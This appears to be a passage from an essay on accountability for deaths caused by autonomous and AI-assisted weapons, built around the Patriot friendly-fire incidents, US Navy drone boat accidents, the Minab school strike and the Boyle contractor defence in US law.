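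Deaths that are nobody's fault also happen outside war. A patient may die of a known complication although the surgeon did everything right, and few people conclude that surgery is immoral. Sparrow accepts that war involves accidents, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often a machine would fail without any human being at fault. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later granted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, though he still defended the intuition that something is wrong with such targeting.

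### Blaming the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

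In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but found no basis for charging the company. Federal accident investigators also criticised the driver, but they found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing, and that Uber had done too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent.

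Operators are sometimes at fault, though. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Navy found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while the crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them.

Elish and Sparrow could both be right, because people may look for someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. Three military cases help test their claims, though none is a proven case of a machine choosing its own goals.

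### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) traces the first mistake partly to the software's design. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado's descent matched them. The investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

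Buyers and testers had warnings. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, yet nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, later wrote that tests had also shown the system misclassifying tracks, and that neither software upgrades nor training had adequately addressed the problem.

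The crew had about a minute to decide, and less information than they should have had. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too. The crew didn't know that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

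The task force also pointed out that the war was very different from the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed the Patriot to counter. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four such errors, almost half the number of real missiles.

This case gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people made identifiable mistakes in design, buying and training. It doesn't fit Elish's claim very well either, since the British summary listed software criteria, doctrine and procedures among the causes instead of blaming only the crew. The Patriot applied fixed rules to a target and did not form a goal. But people who knew about a weakness failed to get it fixed or prepare the crew for it, and the same could happen with a machine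 that forms its own goals.

### The drone boat accidents of 2025

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests. In one, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Weeks later, off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic, made the two boats that collided.

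An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Each developer could therefore have understood its own product without knowing how the products would behave together. The buyers chose to combine products from several companies, so somebody had to test the connections between them.

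Tests are the right place to discover such faults, as long as nobody is in danger when they appear. The captain evidently didn't expect the boat under tow to accelerate. Reuters did not report whether the testers had foreseen this danger, whether anyone had warned the captain or which official had accepted the risk.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The consequences reached a developer as well as the people at the scene, contrary to what Elish's claim would suggest. Pausing a contract is not a finding of fault, though. Without a published investigation, outsiders can't tell how to divide the blame or whether either boat chose anything, since a stray command can also make a boat accelerate.

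### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has recorded at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. Weapons experts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

The building had once belonged to the naval base next door but was walled off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils. According to press accounts of the preliminary military inquiry cited by Airwars, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for that agency.

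AI's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

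The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts about old intelligence. CNN's three sources said that people had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck it. If both reports are right, the military had a recommendation to attack the site and warnings about the intelligence behind such targets, though perhaps from different programs.

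The buyers may also have contributed. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. Public accounts don't reveal whether testers had ever checked how Maven handles a site that is no longer military.

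Retired General David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month. If one in 1,000 had become a civilian site since it was last checked, 13 of those targets would have been civilian sites. Faster targeting would leave less time to notice such changes before a strike.

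Minab is therefore not a case of a machine choosing its own goals, and may not even be a case of AI error. Officers working from paper maps with the same old data could have chosen the same coordinates. But Sparrow anticipated part of the problem in 2007, when he asked whether a pilot who relies on wrong information from an AI, but makes the decision to fire, is still responsible for the attack. At Minab, people could have discovered that the information was old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of that information as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

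Sparrow also argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The families in Minab still lack an official answer because the Pentagon has not published its findings. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that investigators had submitted the findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

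The case also suggests extending Elish's argument to software, which can be wrongly blamed as easily as an operator can. IBTimes UK blamed an AI system in its headline, but people had let the intelligence go out of date and cut the staff who might have caught the mistake.

### Command responsibility

Criminal liability requires more than a mistake. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior may be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the superior had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court applies a version of this rule to military commanders. The United States is not a party to that treaty, but in 1946 its Supreme Court let stand the death sentence of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a military commission had convicted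 on similar grounds.

The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. It requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and crimes usually require a state of mind that a court is unlikely to attribute to a patrol vessel. The commander also can't punish the vessel. Prosecutors would probably have to charge the commander directly, for example with launching an attack knowing it would be indiscriminate.

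The commander's responsibility would then depend on what they knew. Suppose the armed vessel came with a one-page summary warning that about 72% of its attacks in a fishing ground would hit fishing boats. A commander who read this and still sent the vessel there with its weapon active could hardly claim ignorance. If the summary omitted that figure, the commander might have a good defence, and investigators should ask who left it out.

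War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. A careless mistake may therefore not be a war crime, but it could still break military law or end a career. The state is also responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and may owe reparations for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) had called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that a school was there. To convict anyone, prosecutors would need evidence of what that person knew, so it matters who saw the warnings CNN described.

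### The contractor's defence

Victims may also try to sue the developer. In the United States, the main obstacle is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988 by five votes to four. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a training crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

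1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that juries shouldn't second-guess the government's choices by making its suppliers pay for them. It added the third condition because suppliers might otherwise have an incentive to keep quiet about dangers.

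In April 2026, the Court declined to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor had wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at a base in Afghanistan. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Hencely sued Fluor, relying largely on the Army's own investigation, and alleged that the company had failed to supervise the bomber as Army policy required. Lower courts had blocked the lawsuit because Fluor was supporting combat operations under military command.

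The justices allowed the suit by six votes to three, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that federal law does not block such claims when the government neither required nor authorised the conduct. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* says *Boyle* applies only when the government directed the contractor to do the very thing at issue.

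### Can anyone specify a machine's goals precisely?

In *Boyle*'s example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer remains free to add a safety feature that state law requires. Similarly, a contract that requires the patrol vessel to ignore 90% of false distress calls specifies a result and leaves the developer to decide how the software achieves it.

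The navy could approve some parts more precisely, namely the list of tasks, the values of 10 and 40, and the crossover at 0.25. If the vessel then left a survey because of those values, the developer could fairly say that the navy had approved that choice.

The learned distress estimator is harder to specify. An official could sign off on a file containing a million learned numbers, but a federal appeals court held in 1989 that the government's approval must be more than a rubber stamp. The developer would have a better argument if navy engineers had examined the training data, studied the results near the crossover and asked for changes. Even then, the engineers would have approved a method of producing judgements rather than each judgement. Courts don't appear to have decided whether approving a method is precise enough for a system that forms goals.

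Suppose the unarmed vessel rams a fishing boat and kills someone, and the family sues the developer in an American court. The defence would depend on the cause:

| Cause of the collision | Precise specification? | Vessel conformed? | Developer warned the navy? | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The navy approved a 20-metre limit for rescues, which was too short in a swell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
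| A coding error made the run-time monitor switch at 235 metres instead of 335 | Yes | No | Doesn't matter | Probably not |
| The approved radar often missed wooden boats in rain, and the developer hid this | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The estimator mistook an idle boat for one in distress, and the contract set only an accuracy rate | Doubtful | Unclear from one accident | Depends on what the developer knew | Uncertain |

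In the last case, one wrong choice can't show that the vessel failed to meet its specification, because the contract allows it to answer one false call in ten. The family would need records of many calls. Answering 12 of 60 false calls would be good evidence of failure, because a vessel that just met the requirement would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The family might struggle to get those records if they were secret.

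The third condition gives a developer a legal reason to disclose limitations, such as a lack of night recordings, even if it fears annoying its customer. But it covers only dangers the developer knows about. A developer that never tests its estimator on faked calls has nothing to disclose about them, so buyers and testers still have to make sure that someone tests for such dangers.

The same rules can leave a victim's family with nobody to sue. If the victim was a sailor, the family generally couldn't sue the government, because since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred most claims for injuries connected with military service. If the navy had also approved the fatal design in detail, *Boyle* would probably protect the developer from liability. The family might then receive no damages, even if they knew which official had approved the 20-metre limit.
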